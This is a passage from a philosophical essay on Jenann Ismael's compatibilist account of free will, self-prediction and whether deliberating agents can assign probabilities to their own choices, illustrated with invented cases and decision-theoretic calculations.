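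A defender of the consequence argument will say that the decision was just as fixed as the bus ride. A compatibilist can answer that when we say Mara *could* have cycled, we usually mean that she had a bicycle, knew how to ride it, and would have taken it if she had decided to. We keep those facts fixed and let her decision vary. On this kind of defence, the possibility that determinism rules out differs from the one that free will requires. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks that philosophers still underestimate this defence. Determinism does rule out Mara's cycling given exactly the same past and laws, and nothing in Ismael's account gives her the ability to do that. The remaining dispute is whether free will requires that ability, which an account of causation can't settle.

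### Does treating a decision as an intervention assume freedom?

Mara's narrow model treats her decision as a free variable, with no arrows leading into it. But her decision does have causes, and whether it is free is what's in dispute. A critic could say that Ismael assumes Mara's freedom in building the model and then presents it as a result.

The worry would be serious if interventions had to be free actions. Some earlier theories defined causes by what a free agent could bring about, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents the modern idea of an intervention as a better foundation. Ismael brings the agent back in. In 2007 she admitted this looks like a backward step, but argued that causal thinking belongs to the point of view of someone deciding what to do, for whom their own actions count as interventions.

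An intervention doesn't have to involve free will, as medical trials show. To test a drug, a hospital can assign patients to the drug or a dummy pill using a deterministic program that produces numbers in no obvious order. Every assignment has a complete physical cause, but it is still a good intervention because its causes have nothing to do with how ill the patients are. "Free" here means that the variable doesn't depend on the other things in the model, so a fully determined event can be free.

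This answer has a less welcome consequence for Ismael. If the computer's assignment is a free variable, then the fact that Mara's decision is also a free variable gives her no freedom that the computer lacks. Ismael can then distinguish them only by her account of self-governance, since Mara compares the options and chooses according to what she cares about, while the computer doesn't weigh anything up.

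Decisions also don't always qualify as interventions. Suppose Mara goes running mainly on days when she already feels well. Her diary will show that she feels better on days when she runs, even if running does nothing for her. Her decision isn't independent of the other causes of how she feels, so the diary exaggerates the benefit. If she knows how she felt each morning, she can correct for this by comparing only days when she felt the same in the morning, but an influence she never notices will still mislead her. Ismael claims only that deliberate action breaks such correlations in many cases. This is an empirical claim about how people behave, and it could be wrong for any particular decision.

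### Governing oneself without being the ultimate source

This would not satisfy the philosopher Galen Strawson. He complained that Daniel Dennett's view of freedom, which is close to Ismael's, does not give people the "ultimate, buck-stopping responsibility" they believe they have. The whole course of Mara's life might still have been fixed before her parents met. She governs herself using values that came from her genes and upbringing, neither of which she chose.

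Ismael replies in part that people help to make themselves. In the interview with Lomeña Cantos, she describes how a person reflects on her experiences, selects from them, and shapes them into a set of values and hopes, much as a writer turns events into a story. Those values then give her what Ismael calls pivotal control. Fixing everything in a person's surroundings would not fix what she does, because that also depends on her decisions. Mara may have started cycling because her father did, but if she stopped in her twenties and took it up again after thinking about what sort of life she wanted, her liking for it is now partly her own doing.

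Strawson can reply that the Mara who reconsidered her life at 25 used standards she already had. If she had chosen those too, she must have used still earlier ones. Eventually we reach a small child who hadn't chosen anything. A person can revise many of her values, but she can't have chosen the ones she started with.

Indeterminism wouldn't help, since Mara wouldn't have chosen a value that a random event gave her either. To be the ultimate source of what she does, she would have had to create herself from nothing, and no physics could make that possible. Ismael therefore thinks we should give up the demand. She agrees that her account may not preserve what people ordinarily believe about freedom, and compares it with general relativity, which didn't preserve what they believed about space and time.

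The comparison works better for choosing than for blaming. Mara can compare the bus with the bicycle without having created herself. But when a judge sends someone to prison because he deserves to suffer for what he did, it may matter a great deal that he didn't choose the character he started with. Ismael says in a note to *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* that she has concentrated on treating choice as a free variable, and that holding people responsible for their choices needs a separate argument.

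## Why must an agent decide in order to know what it will decide?

Mara could forecast her own choice from the weather, as her colleague does, but she would still have to decide before she could get to work. Ismael thinks any agent inside the world it represents is in this position, however much it knows. Her argument combines a point about probability, which applies to any link in the middle of a causal chain, with a point about decisions, which applies only to the agent making the decision.

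### The decision diagram

Ismael labels the five points of her diagram of action like this:

A → B → E ← C, D

A is the part of the agent's history that influences the action E only through the decision B, while C and D are influences, such as hunger, that reach the action by other routes. As in Mara's case, the decision screens off the history:

P(E | B, A) = P(E | B)

An observer who doesn't know the decision has to estimate it. She works out how likely each decision is, given the history, and then how likely the action is after each decision:

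P(E | A) = P(E | B) × P(B | A) + P(E | not B) × P(not B | A)

Suppose Omar has a chronic illness and must choose between taking medicine for the rest of his life and having a risky operation that might cure him. Of patients with a history like his, 70% decide to have the operation. Of those who decide to have it, 95% go through with it, while the rest catch an infection that rules it out or lose their nerve at the hospital. Of those who decide against it, 10% have it anyway, because they collapse and need it in an emergency. All of these figures are invented. A nurse who knows only Omar's history should calculate

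0.95 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.665 + 0.03 = 0.695

and give the operation a probability of 69.5%.

Now Omar decides to have the operation. His own probability that he will have it should go to 95%, whatever it was before. If only 20% of similar patients chose the operation, the nurse's forecast would have been 27%, but Omar would still be at 95% after deciding. If he had decided against it, he would be at 10%. Once he has decided, the figures on how patients like him decide no longer affect his prediction, but the figures on what happens after a decision still do, since he could catch an infection like anyone else. Ismael likewise thinks that an agent's decisions feed into its predictions without being constrained by them, and that the agent should temper its expectations by how reliably it does what it decides.

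So far Omar has no special position. If he tells the nurse what he has decided, her forecast also rises to 95%. Until he decides, the 70% is relevant to what he will do, because screening off makes it irrelevant only to someone who knows the decision. So the diagram alone can't show that he may ignore evidence about his own choice. Ismael needs a further reason why Omar, unlike the nurse, can fill in the value of B without any evidence.

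### A statement that makes itself true

Her reason is that he can't get it wrong. If a computer were asked which word is about to appear on its screen, it could answer without the evidence a bystander would need, because whatever word it displays in reply is the word that appears. If the answer also has effects elsewhere, perhaps because somebody in the room will act on it, a computer with preferences could pick the answer whose effects it liked best.

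Ismael thinks "What will I decide?" is this sort of question for the person deciding. Suppose Omar has to give the surgeon his answer at ten. At that moment, "I will decide at ten to have the operation" amounts to "I decide to have the operation", and by affirming it he decides. To affirm it, he has to settle the question in his own mind and not merely say the words, since he could say them to satisfy his family while still undecided.

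People don't always do what they decide to do. But Omar can't be wrong about what he is deciding when he affirms it, because his affirmation and his decision are a single event. The nurse's belief that he will choose the operation is a separate event from his choice, so her belief can turn out to be false.

Ismael calls this positive interference, where a representation helps to make itself true. It also occurs between people. When an influential analyst predicts that a share price will rise, investors buy and the price goes up. A man who fears that his commitment-shy lover will leave may drive her away by fretting. These prophecies work through other people's reactions, so they can fail. No such step separates Omar's affirming that he chooses the operation from his choosing it, although many things could still prevent the operation itself.

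Philosophers call this licence to affirm any of several answers *epistemic freedom*. Omar can affirm any of them without risking error about what he will decide, though he may still choose badly. He has no evidence to defer to, so he has to go by what he wants and what he thinks the operation will do for him. He also can't wait and see what he decides because, as Ismael points out in a note, waiting doesn't generally produce a decision.

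Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, points out that accounts of epistemic freedom can be used either to explain why people seem free when they aren't, or to say what their freedom consists in. These accounts have the advantage of appealing only to ordinary beliefs, which are less mysterious than the appearance of freedom. But this also means that epistemic freedom alone isn't enough to establish which use is right.

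### Going to be sick and going for a walk

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what separates "I'm going to be sick" from "I'm going to go for a walk". Both are statements about the speaker's future that may be true. Ismael answers that the remark about the walk expresses an act that affirms itself and makes what it predicts more likely, while the remark about being sick reports what the evidence suggests.

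In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the speaker's reasons. A tennis player might predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or she might decide to lose it, perhaps to save her strength. Either way she expects to lose. When she predicts, she uses evidence to answer the question of whether she will lose, which she could ask about anybody. When she decides, she answers the question of whether *to* lose by considering reasons to lose.

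Ismael says that an agent picks the answer whose effects it prefers. Ismael's account needs a condition like this because some beliefs make themselves true without being intentions. An insomniac who thinks "I won't sleep tonight" may stay awake because of that thought, but he hasn't decided to stay awake. He based the belief on last night's trouble sleeping and would give it up if he could. Omar, by contrast, settles on the operation because of what he thinks it will do for him. Self-fulfilment alone would not rule out the insomniac's belief as an intention, but the preference condition does.

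### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

If nobody in Omar's position can know what he will decide until he decides, it may seem that he merely lacks a piece of information. In her 2025 response, Ismael distinguishes three reasons why someone may not know something.

In ignorance, something hides a fact from us, as a wall blocks a view. In disturbance, trying to learn a fact changes it. Someone who opens a fridge to see whether the light is on turns it on by opening the door. She doesn't find out whether the light was on before, but it either was or wasn't, and a camera inside the fridge would have recorded which. In interference, a camera wouldn't help, because there is nothing to record until the agent has formed the representation.

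In one example from the response, a detective first suspects a burglary that went wrong, then the husband, and then the butler, but these changes of mind have no effect on who committed the crime. In the other, a patient lies awake deciding on a risky procedure, then against it, then for it again. Whether the patient has the procedure depends on the patient's final decision.

Zijian Zhu, one of the commentators on "The Open Universe", asks why the patient can't regard himself as having had different views at different times about one fixed piece of reality. Ismael replies that people can do this about most things, but not about their own view or something that varies with it. She accepts that there is a truth about what the patient will do, writing that "the objective facts are the objective facts", but she claims that he can't treat this fact as already there to discover while he is still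 producing it.

She also compares interference to reaching for a floating object and pushing it away in the process. The comparison is imperfect because the object had a definite position before anyone reached for it, which makes the case look more like the fridge. The patient had no existing decision for his thinking to disturb.

Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. An agent's uncertainty is *epistemic* when it comes from a lack of knowledge, and *agentive* when she hasn't yet made full use of her power to decide. Omar has both. He doesn't know whether the operation would cure him, and more medical research could help with that. He also doesn't know whether he will have the operation, and there research can only give him better reasons for a choice he still has to make.

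### A chess program's first move

This doesn't depend on human psychology, and Ismael also applies it to a deterministic chess program. Suppose the program is calculating how a game will go. If it isn't playing in that game, it can work through the moves one after another, even if White is an exact copy of the program starting in the same state. But if the program is playing White, the calculation soon reaches the program's own first move. The game will go one way if it advances the king's pawn and another way if it advances the queen's pawn, and which happens depends on a decision it hasn't made. The program's entry for its decision at this point can't be false, whichever move it enters.

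The players have to wait to decide their later moves as well. White's second move depends on Black's reply to the first, and Black can't work out that reply until White has moved. Neither player can forecast the whole game at the start, because every stage depends on a choice that one of them has yet to make.

Running the calculation for its copy doesn't give the program a reliable way to learn its move before choosing it. The program might find that the copy advances the king's pawn and conclude that it will do the same. If it then plays that move because of the result, running the calculation was its way of choosing. If it treats the result as a prediction and reconsiders, it has information the copy didn't have, so the copy is no longer a reliable guide to what it will do.

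Ismael says that at the program's first move there are "multiple consistent solutions". These are consistent only in the sense that each would have been a correct answer if the program had given it. The program's code and physical state together permit only one move, because the program is deterministic, and Ismael allows it full information about that state. An engineer with a copy of the code could still find out beforehand which answer the program was going to give.

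### An hour before the decision

Ismael's argument can suggest any of three conclusions:

- *Self-prediction is impossible.* An agent can't have a well-founded belief about what it will decide until it has decided.
- *The decision supersedes the prediction.* Once the agent has decided, evidence about what it was going to decide no longer bears on what it will do.
- *Self-prediction is unstable.* An agent that holds a prediction of its own decision can act on it, and may decide differently as a result.

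Predicting a decision and making it are easy to confuse because, at the moment of decision, affirming an answer and choosing it are the same act. A prediction made an hour earlier is distinct from the decision.

At nine o'clock, Omar thinks, "At ten I will decide to have the operation." This is a prediction rather than a decision, so thinking it doesn't make it true, and he needs evidence for it, just as the nurse would. He has plenty, since he knows how similar patients choose, that he has always preferred a risk to a long nuisance, and that his wife, whose advice he usually takes, is in favour. He may be confident and he may be right, though philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deliberating should assign a probability to his own choice. He could also try to make sure by deciding at nine, but that would replace his prediction with a decision, and he could still change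 his mind before ten.

Self-prediction is therefore possible, though some of Ismael's earlier wording suggests otherwise. In 2019 she wrote that agents can't stabilise their beliefs about their future until they have made their choices, but in 2025 she said that she can predict herself "in all kinds of ways" and that this is compatible with the openness of her future.

The claim that the decision supersedes the prediction passes the test easily. However confident Omar was at nine, his probability of having the operation goes to 95% or 10% when he decides at ten. But forecasts in general can be superseded. Someone who looks out of the window at ten and sees that it is dry also stops relying on a forecast of rain at ten. So if the future is open to Omar in a way that the weather isn't, there must be some other reason.

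Instability comes closer to what Ismael wants. She describes a woman who goes back and forth all night over a big decision and settles on the cautious option. The woman's partner says he knew she would do that, and she does the opposite in a burst of anger. Omar's nine o'clock prediction could provoke him in the same way. He might think that he always takes the risk and it is time he stopped.

A prediction that an agent *could* overturn may still be stable if the agent has no wish to overturn it. Hieronymi describes what she calls happy cases, in which people are certain they will do what they also think they should do. In one, a woman trusts her best friend's assurance that she will adopt a child, and admits that she will. She hasn't decided to, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend predicts she will. As she slowly comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to forget the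 prediction. If anything, her progress confirms that her friend knows her well.

In a stranger case, a man who keeps skipping his morning walk pays neuroscientists to use a chip in his brain to make sure he decides to go at 7:30. One cold morning he resolves to stay on the couch, though he remains sure that they will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he might as well go. Even though he was certain he would decide to walk, he still has to make the decision, and he does so without losing confidence in the chip.

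Hieronymi argues that people confuse a future that is certain with one that nobody can influence. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness whatever she does, so her future is uncertain even though it doesn't depend on her decisions. The woman who will adopt the child is certain of her future, but it still depends on her decision. On this view, an open future has to depend on what the agent decides, but the agent can be certain of it.

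Ismael can accept most of this, since she now says that an agent can predict itself correctly if it chooses to do what it predicts. The instability that remains is that Omar's prediction wouldn't stop him from choosing something else if he came to want it. This is weaker than saying that his beliefs about his choice can't settle before he chooses, but it fits how people use such beliefs. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents have a responsibility to manage themselves, and seem to need predictions of their own voluntary conduct to do it. Suppose Omar wants the operation but foresees that he will lose his nerve at ten. He can ask his sister to come with him, and if she steadies him, his prediction will turn out false because he acted on it.

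The argument also doesn't require an agent who is inclined to defy predictions. Carlo Rovelli, in *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, says that he at first gave too much weight to the paradoxes in her article, such as the computer that can't truthfully answer whether its next word will be "no". He came to think that the future would look open without them, because an agent's knowledge affects what it does. Ismael agrees. A completely docile Omar who always did what he expected to do would still have to decide, and his decision would still affect what happened.

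An agent often doesn't need to decide in order to know what it will decide, since good evidence an hour beforehand may be enough. But however good the evidence is, the agent still has to make the decision. At ten o'clock, Omar can't find his answer by consulting his nine o'clock forecast unless he makes that forecast his reason for choosing.

### Seth Lloyd's argument from computation

The physicist Seth Lloyd reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. In Ismael's account of his argument, Lloyd treats a person as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, trying to predict its own next decision. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Lloyd infers that the person has no general technique for finding out whether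 she will reach a decision at all. To find out what she will decide, she generally has to do something at least as complicated as simulating her whole process of deciding. The easiest way to find out, and the only sure one, is to deliberate. Lloyd offers this to explain why people think they are free.

Ismael calls the argument "rather peculiar" because she thinks it misidentifies what stops an agent from knowing its decision in advance. Suppose Omar gets a device that can simulate his deliberation in one second. On Lloyd's explanation, Omar should lose his reason for thinking he is free, but on Ismael's he should keep it, because once he reads the result he can take it into account and decide against it. Neither a faster computer nor a solution to the halting problem would prevent this.

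The device does seem to favour Ismael's explanation. Lloyd's argument also has limits. Turing's result rules out a method that works for all programs, but it leaves room for good predictions of a particular one. Omar also cannot deliberate for ever, because by ten o'clock he will either have agreed to the operation or not. But Lloyd's argument, unlike Ismael's, would also limit an observer who kept her predictions to herself, because she too would have to match the complexity of Omar's deliberation.

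Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, give a computational argument that doesn't need unlimited memory. To predict in full detail what it will do, a finite machine must contain a representation of itself and the processing power to use it. If the prediction can affect the rest of the machine, the machine must represent these additions too, which requires further additions, without end. No finite machine can therefore predict itself completely, and the quickest way for it to find out what it will do is to do it.

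This rules out only complete predictions. Omar's nine o'clock forecast doesn't track every neuron, and it would be good enough if it correctly predicted the word "yes". The regress also starts only if the prediction can affect what it predicts. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller base their objection to Ismael on that condition.

### Predictions kept from the decider

Their example is Pippa, who works in Michigan and has an offer of an academic job in Hong Kong. She gathers information about both jobs and starts to deliberate. Her friend Janet thinks she is wasting her time, because she is obviously going to stay. If Janet keeps this to herself, it has no effect on Pippa. Then Pippa takes a break and has the same thought, because she knows enough about her own psychology to be almost certain that she will stay. She goes back to deliberating anyway and eventually decides to stay. She and Janet both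 predicted her decision correctly, and for the same reasons.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller explain this by dividing Pippa's mind, roughly, into a part that deliberates and a part that guesses what the deliberating part will do. The guess doesn't influence the deliberation, so the regress never starts, and Pippa's guess is no more problematic than Janet's. They conclude that it may be parts of a mind, rather than whole people, that take the standpoint of an agent. A process of deliberation can't predict its own outcome except by reaching it, but other processes can, even in the same mind. And if Pippa can watch her own deliberation like any other natural process, it isn't obvious why her future should seem open to her.

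Ismael agrees that such predictions are possible, as long as they don't reach the process that decides. Her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and she doesn't think this takes the choice away from her. She argues that the need to keep a prediction from the decider shows who has the final say. If he tells her what she is about to order, she can order something else. Her order determines whether his prediction is right, but doesn't have to depend on that prediction.

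Part of Ismael's reply applies equally well to the weather. Whether a forecast of rain is correct depends on whether it rains, and the rain doesn't depend on the forecast, but that isn't enough to give the clouds the final say. Unlike the clouds, Ismael can take her husband's prediction into account, and sometimes would. Her reply therefore depends on the decider's ability to use a prediction that reaches it.

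This is enough for Janet's opinion, which doesn't interfere with Pippa's choice because Pippa hasn't heard it. If she heard it, she could react. Pippa's own guess is harder to deal with, because she knows about it and carries on as before. Ismael's reply still works if she could have used the guess in her deliberation but didn't care to. But if the two parts of her mind are uncoupled, she has a prediction that couldn't have changed her decision even if she had wanted it to.

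Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think that people's predictions about themselves often have no effect on their behaviour. A man may foresee every afternoon that he will drink too much that evening, wish that he wouldn't, and do it anyway. In Ismael's terms, his future is less open in that respect than that of Omar, who can call his sister. This fits her view that self-government comes in degrees, but it means that the openness she describes depends on how well the parts of a particular mind are connected. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller want to test whether people who can observe their own deliberation dispassionately also experience time differently, and Ismael likes the idea.

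## Can a deliberating agent assign probabilities to its own choices?

An hour before he must give the surgeon his decision, Omar has good evidence that he will choose the operation. He might naturally assign that choice a probability, such as 70%. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that Omar shouldn't do this while he is still making up his mind. In Levi's slogan, deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, the nurse may assign a probability to Omar's choice, and Omar may assign probabilities to choices he will face next year, but not to the options he is weighing now. The philosopher and decision theorist Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find such probabilities absurd. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek replies that he doesn't find them absurd.

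Levi's rule would give Ismael a quick argument for an open future. If Levi is right, every deliberating agent lacks probabilities for its own choices, and no evidence could justify assigning them.

### Betting on one's own choice

A common way to measure how strongly people believe something is to see which bets they accept. If Mara would pay up to 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. She should then pay up to £7 for one that pays £10.

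Now suppose the tickets are on her own journey, and she always travels as she decides. This morning cycling is worth £5 to her and the bus is worth £3. If she buys a ticket that pays out if she takes the bus, and then takes the bus, she gains the payout minus the ticket's price. She will do this only if that gain is more than £2.

| Ticket on the bus | Price divided by payout | Value of the bus plus the gain | What Mara does |
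|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 50p, pays £1 | 0.5 | £3.50 | Refuses and cycles |
| Costs £5, pays £10 | 0.5 | £8 | Buys and takes the bus |
| Costs £97, pays £100 | 0.97 | £6 | Buys and takes the bus |

The first two tickets have the same odds, but she refuses one and buys the other. If her bets revealed a probability, the first would put her probability of taking the bus at 0.5 or below, and the third would put it at 0.97 or above. Her choices depend only on the size of the gain. Spohn concluded that she has no probability for taking the bus, because a probability should give a stable betting price.

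Levi's version works even with tiny stakes. Mara would pay 99p for a £1 ticket on the bicycle, because she can cycle, which she prefers anyway, and collect the pound. She would pay nothing for a £1 ticket on the bus, because she would have to give up £2 worth of cycling to win it. Her bets therefore give cycling a probability of 1 and the bus a probability of 0, but if she is already certain that she will cycle, she has nothing left to decide.

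*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) sets out a reply by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who objects that offering the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. Mara will probably cycle if no bet is offered, but she will probably take the bus if a bet lets her gain £5 by doing so. The bet is therefore a bad measure of her probability, but that doesn't show she has none, just as a gauge that lets air out of a tyre doesn't show that the tyre had no pressure. Rabinowicz adds that the argument would rule out too much, because a large enough gain would also change how Mara travels next Tuesday, and people on Levi's side of the debate usually let her assign a probability to that.

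These replies work unless we define a probability as a readiness to bet at certain odds. Someone who does so can keep Spohn's conclusion, but it then has little bearing on whether Mara can be fairly confident that she will cycle.

### When one option is clearly best

Levi's other argument doesn't rely on bets. He thinks principles of rational choice should sometimes rule out an available option. Suppose Mara is sure she will choose rationally, and she has worked out that cycling is best. If she assigns probabilities to her options, she has to be certain that she will cycle. For Levi, an option she is certain she won't take is no longer available to her. Cycling is then the only available option, so the advice to choose the best available option rules out nothing. Levi avoids this result by denying that she can assign probabilities to her options.

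The certainty Levi has in mind is stronger than a probability of 1. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he points out that if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads has probability 1 of settling at one half, but it might still never settle. To be certain in Levi's sense, Mara would have to rule out the bus altogether.

Hájek replies that Mara can be certain she will choose the best option without yet knowing which option that is. She deliberates to find out, and in the meantime she can think each option is fairly likely. If Levi answers that an ideally rational agent would see the best option at once, then such an agent would never deliberate, and the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". Hájek also denies that certainty removes an option, since a diner who is certain she will choose the red wine can still choose the white.

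He also shows how far the ban would extend. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and he is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His probability that she will worry must equal his probability that he will go to Iraq, so if he can't assign one, he can't assign the other. Or suppose a woman reads about an unnamed person's options, tastes and habits, and estimates what that person will choose. Then she discovers that she is that person. It would be odd if she now had to give up her estimate, since she has only gained information.

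### Beliefs that the evidence doesn't settle

The philosopher James Joyce thinks that probabilities for one's own choices are legitimate but unusual. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), he argues, as Ismael does, that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. Agents may therefore let these beliefs follow their preferences, which they may not do with beliefs about the weather. If Omar learns that his surgeon has an excellent record, his probability of choosing the operation can rise because the operation now looks better to him. Figures on what similar patients choose may inform his estimate, but he can still decide otherwise and revise it.

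Joyce was building on the philosopher David Velleman, who introduced the term "epistemic freedom". Velleman thinks that people want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, which gives them an extra motive to do what they expect to do. Fernandes illustrates this with Tamsin, who can't decide whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Whichever she comes to believe she will do, the extra motive is enough to make her do it. She could therefore believe either without being wrong, and Velleman thinks people mistake this freedom of belief for a real possibility of doing either. In his account the belief *causes* the action, whereas for Joyce and Ismael the belief that one is deciding to go to bed *is* the decision.

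Fernandes contrasts both accounts with a third kind, based on ignorance, which she draws from Levi and Tomis Kapitan. On this account, Tamsin seems free partly because her evidence leaves open what she will do. If her partner reliably tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes it, Velleman, Joyce and Ismael can say that she may sensibly go on deliberating, but on the ignorance account she can't. Fernandes's version requires only that Tamsin not rule out any of her options, so she can still deliberate while thinking she is 80% likely to go to bed.

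Fernandes prefers the ignorance account because she thinks the other two misuse the idea of justification. Evidence that someone will have only after forming a belief doesn't justify forming it. For example, Tamsin's son Carlo has noticed that he always gets the Christmas present he expects, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believes that he will get a toy bear, he will be right, and once he has the belief he will have evidence for it. But beforehand he has no more evidence for a bear than for a train, so just picking one to believe in would be wishful thinking.

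This is a good objection to treating a decision as a specially licensed belief, but Ismael could drop that claim. To choose the operation, Omar needs reasons for having it, not evidence that he will choose it. Hieronymi suggests that people are entitled to move directly from such reasons to a decision, and so to an expectation about what they will do, until they learn that they can't rely on themselves.

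Ismael would still have to explain what enables Omar to settle the matter either way. Fernandes imagines a man who is too afraid of crocodiles to form the belief that he will swim in their river, but so stubborn that he would swim if he did believe it. That doesn't make him free to swim, so freedom takes more than having a belief that would come true if he held it. Ismael's best answer is her account of self-governance, on which Omar has a working process that can compare both options and act on either, and the frightened man doesn't.

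Huw Price has treated these accounts as different ways of putting one idea. He argued that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek objects that she has plenty, including her past choices and any slight inclination she already feels. In a 2015 talk, Price suggested instead that she may have probabilities for her options, but that they are "muted", meaning that they don't guide her decision. Price and Yang Liu have since argued that much of the disagreement is about words. Levi's slogan holds if having a probability means being ready to bet, but it can fail if having one means something broader. They think Joyce's claim about evidence comes close to what Levi's side wanted to protect.

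### A gambler who has failed nine times in ten

Ismael agrees with Joyce that evidence about a choice doesn't constrain it. But she also advises agents to temper their expectations by how reliably they do what they decide, which matters a great deal for the gambler in her example, who decides to stop and keeps gambling.

Suppose Victor has sincerely decided to give up gambling ten times but stayed away for a year only once. On Monday he decides again. He is right that he has decided, but his probability of staying away for a year should be about 10%. If it would have been 1% without a decision, deciding has made success ten times as likely. His probability is still far below Omar's 95%, so Victor would be wrong to announce that he will certainly stop because he has decided to.

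Levi could accept this calculation because it uses the probability that Victor stays away *given* that he decides to, not the probability that he makes that decision. Ismael's advice about tempering expectations therefore doesn't depend on who wins the debate.

The harder question is what the 10% describes. Omar might fail to have the operation because he catches an infection, whereas Victor will most likely fail because he stands outside the casino one Friday and decides to go in. Levi would let Victor predict Friday's choice as long as he isn't deliberating about it, but in deciding to stop, Victor is deliberating about every Friday to come. The philosopher Berislav Marušić suggests that people in Victor's position should treat evidence of their weakness as showing how difficult their plan is, and use it to plan rather than to predict. Hieronymi thinks they can use it for both.

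She seems to be right, because Victor needs the low forecast to see that deciding isn't enough and to look for a better decision. He could also give his sister control of his bank account and ask the casino to ban him. If four in ten people who take these steps stay away for a year, his probability of doing so should rise to about 40%. His earlier failures would then be a poor guide, because he would no longer be relying on a resolution alone.

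Victor could also use it badly. Hieronymi describes a gambler, from the work of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who treats his decision as if it would settle the future without further effort. Victor would make the opposite mistake if he reasoned that he will gamble again eventually, so he may as well enjoy himself tonight. Hieronymi discusses a similar case of White's, in which Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later and so tells it now, to impress people. White thinks we may plan around our faults but shouldn't use them to get what we would otherwise have to give up. Pierre would have a better excuse if he told the secret where it would do little harm because he expected to blurt it out later where it would do more. Similarly, Victor may reasonably leave his bank card at home on Friday because he expects to go in.

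### Knowing what one will choose and still choosing

Victor's case counts against Hieronymi's main target, the idea philosophers inherited from Kant that people predict from one standpoint and decide from another. Defenders of this idea often add that people can or must ignore predictions about themselves when they decide, but Victor would decide worse if he ignored his. The woman who trusts her friend's prediction about adopting a child is certain of a choice she still has to make, which defenders often say is impossible.

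Hieronymi traces the trouble to a conflict between what an agent expects of himself and what he wants of himself. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, thinks he ought to write a review but predicts that he won't. His reasons for acting and his evidence point to incompatible futures. If he can't find a way to make himself write, he should decline the invitation to review. The conflict would remain even if he stopped thinking in terms of standpoints.

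In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers people who learn about the future from an oracle whose reports are caused by the future events they describe. Suppose the oracle tells a woman that she will take $1 when she could have $100. Gallow thinks she should still take the $100. If she takes the $1, she may have known that she would, but it wasn't inevitable. Had she taken the $100, the oracle would have said something else or been wrong. Gallow compares her to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting. He can't excuse staying in bed by saying he will miss the meeting anyway, because he knows this only from knowing that he will stay in bed.

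Spohn also argued that probabilities for one's own choices serve no purpose, because people choose the option they like best however likely they are to choose it. Another of Gallow's examples bears on this claim. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his life savings on armour and 10% if he doesn't. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He is tempted to save his money, but he hasn't learned that he would survive without the armour. He may survive because he buys it.

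Gallow counts survival as worth 10 and the savings as worth 1. Let p be the pauper's probability that he will buy the armour. If he is going to buy it, he will survive without his savings, which is worth 10. Had he not bought it, he could have expected 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he isn't going to buy it, he will survive with his savings, which is worth 11, and had he bought it he could have expected 0.9 × 10 = 9. So

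value of buying = 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p

value of not buying = 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p

Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would bring about. On this theory, the agent should buy the armour if p is above 0.2 and keep his money if it is below. His probability for his own choice therefore affects what he should do. Gallow thinks this is a fault in the theory, although he accepts what the theory implies about the worth of each choice. Spohn could take this fault as another reason to keep such probabilities out of decisions, but he couldn't say they never make a difference.

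### Probabilities that follow desires

Herrmann looks for a position between the two sides. He wants an agent to be able to think about itself the same way it thinks about everything else, so he requires its model of the world to include all its own reasoning and to leave out anything it is certain won't happen. In his view, Levi and Spohn break the first requirement because they leave the agent's choices out of its beliefs. He thinks Joyce and Hájek break the second because they say a person can do something she is certain she won't do.

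His own proposal is called desirability tracking. An agent treats a set of outcomes as under its control if, when it learns something that makes one of them more desirable than the others, it also comes to think that outcome more probable. Suppose Omar is waiting for a scan. He expects a good result with a probability of 0.7, and he will prefer the operation if the result is good and the medicine if it is bad. If he controls which treatment he gets and expects to choose rationally, his probability of having the operation is

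1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7

When the scan turns out well, this probability rises to 1. A good result might also make him hope for a sunny afternoon, but it wouldn't make one more likely. Herrmann counts thinking as a way of learning, so Omar's probability could also be 0.7 because he hasn't finished comparing the treatments. Either way, he can have a probability for his own choice because he is still deliberating. Mara's bets fit the same pattern, since the offer of £5 makes the bus more desirable and therefore more likely. For cases of partial control, Herrmann has weaker versions of the condition. These fit Victor, whose probability of stopping might rise only a little if he learned how much his family would gain.

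A drawback of the proposal is that Omar never faces a choice in which he could really go either way. Once he has taken everything relevant into account, he is certain what he will do, and Herrmann agrees with Levi that Omar then has nothing left to decide. Herrmann accepts this and thinks that deliberation is enough for agency.

Herrmann leaves open whether desirability tracking is enough for control. Carlo's presents suggest that it isn't. If Carlo comes to like bears more than trains, and knows that his mother buys what he likes, he should think a bear more likely, even though his mother does the choosing. Herrmann notes that he uses only the agent's own probabilities and desires, while Ismael uses causal models. A causal diagram would separate Carlo from Omar, because in Carlo's case it would have an arrow running through his mother's decision.

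### What Ismael's argument needs

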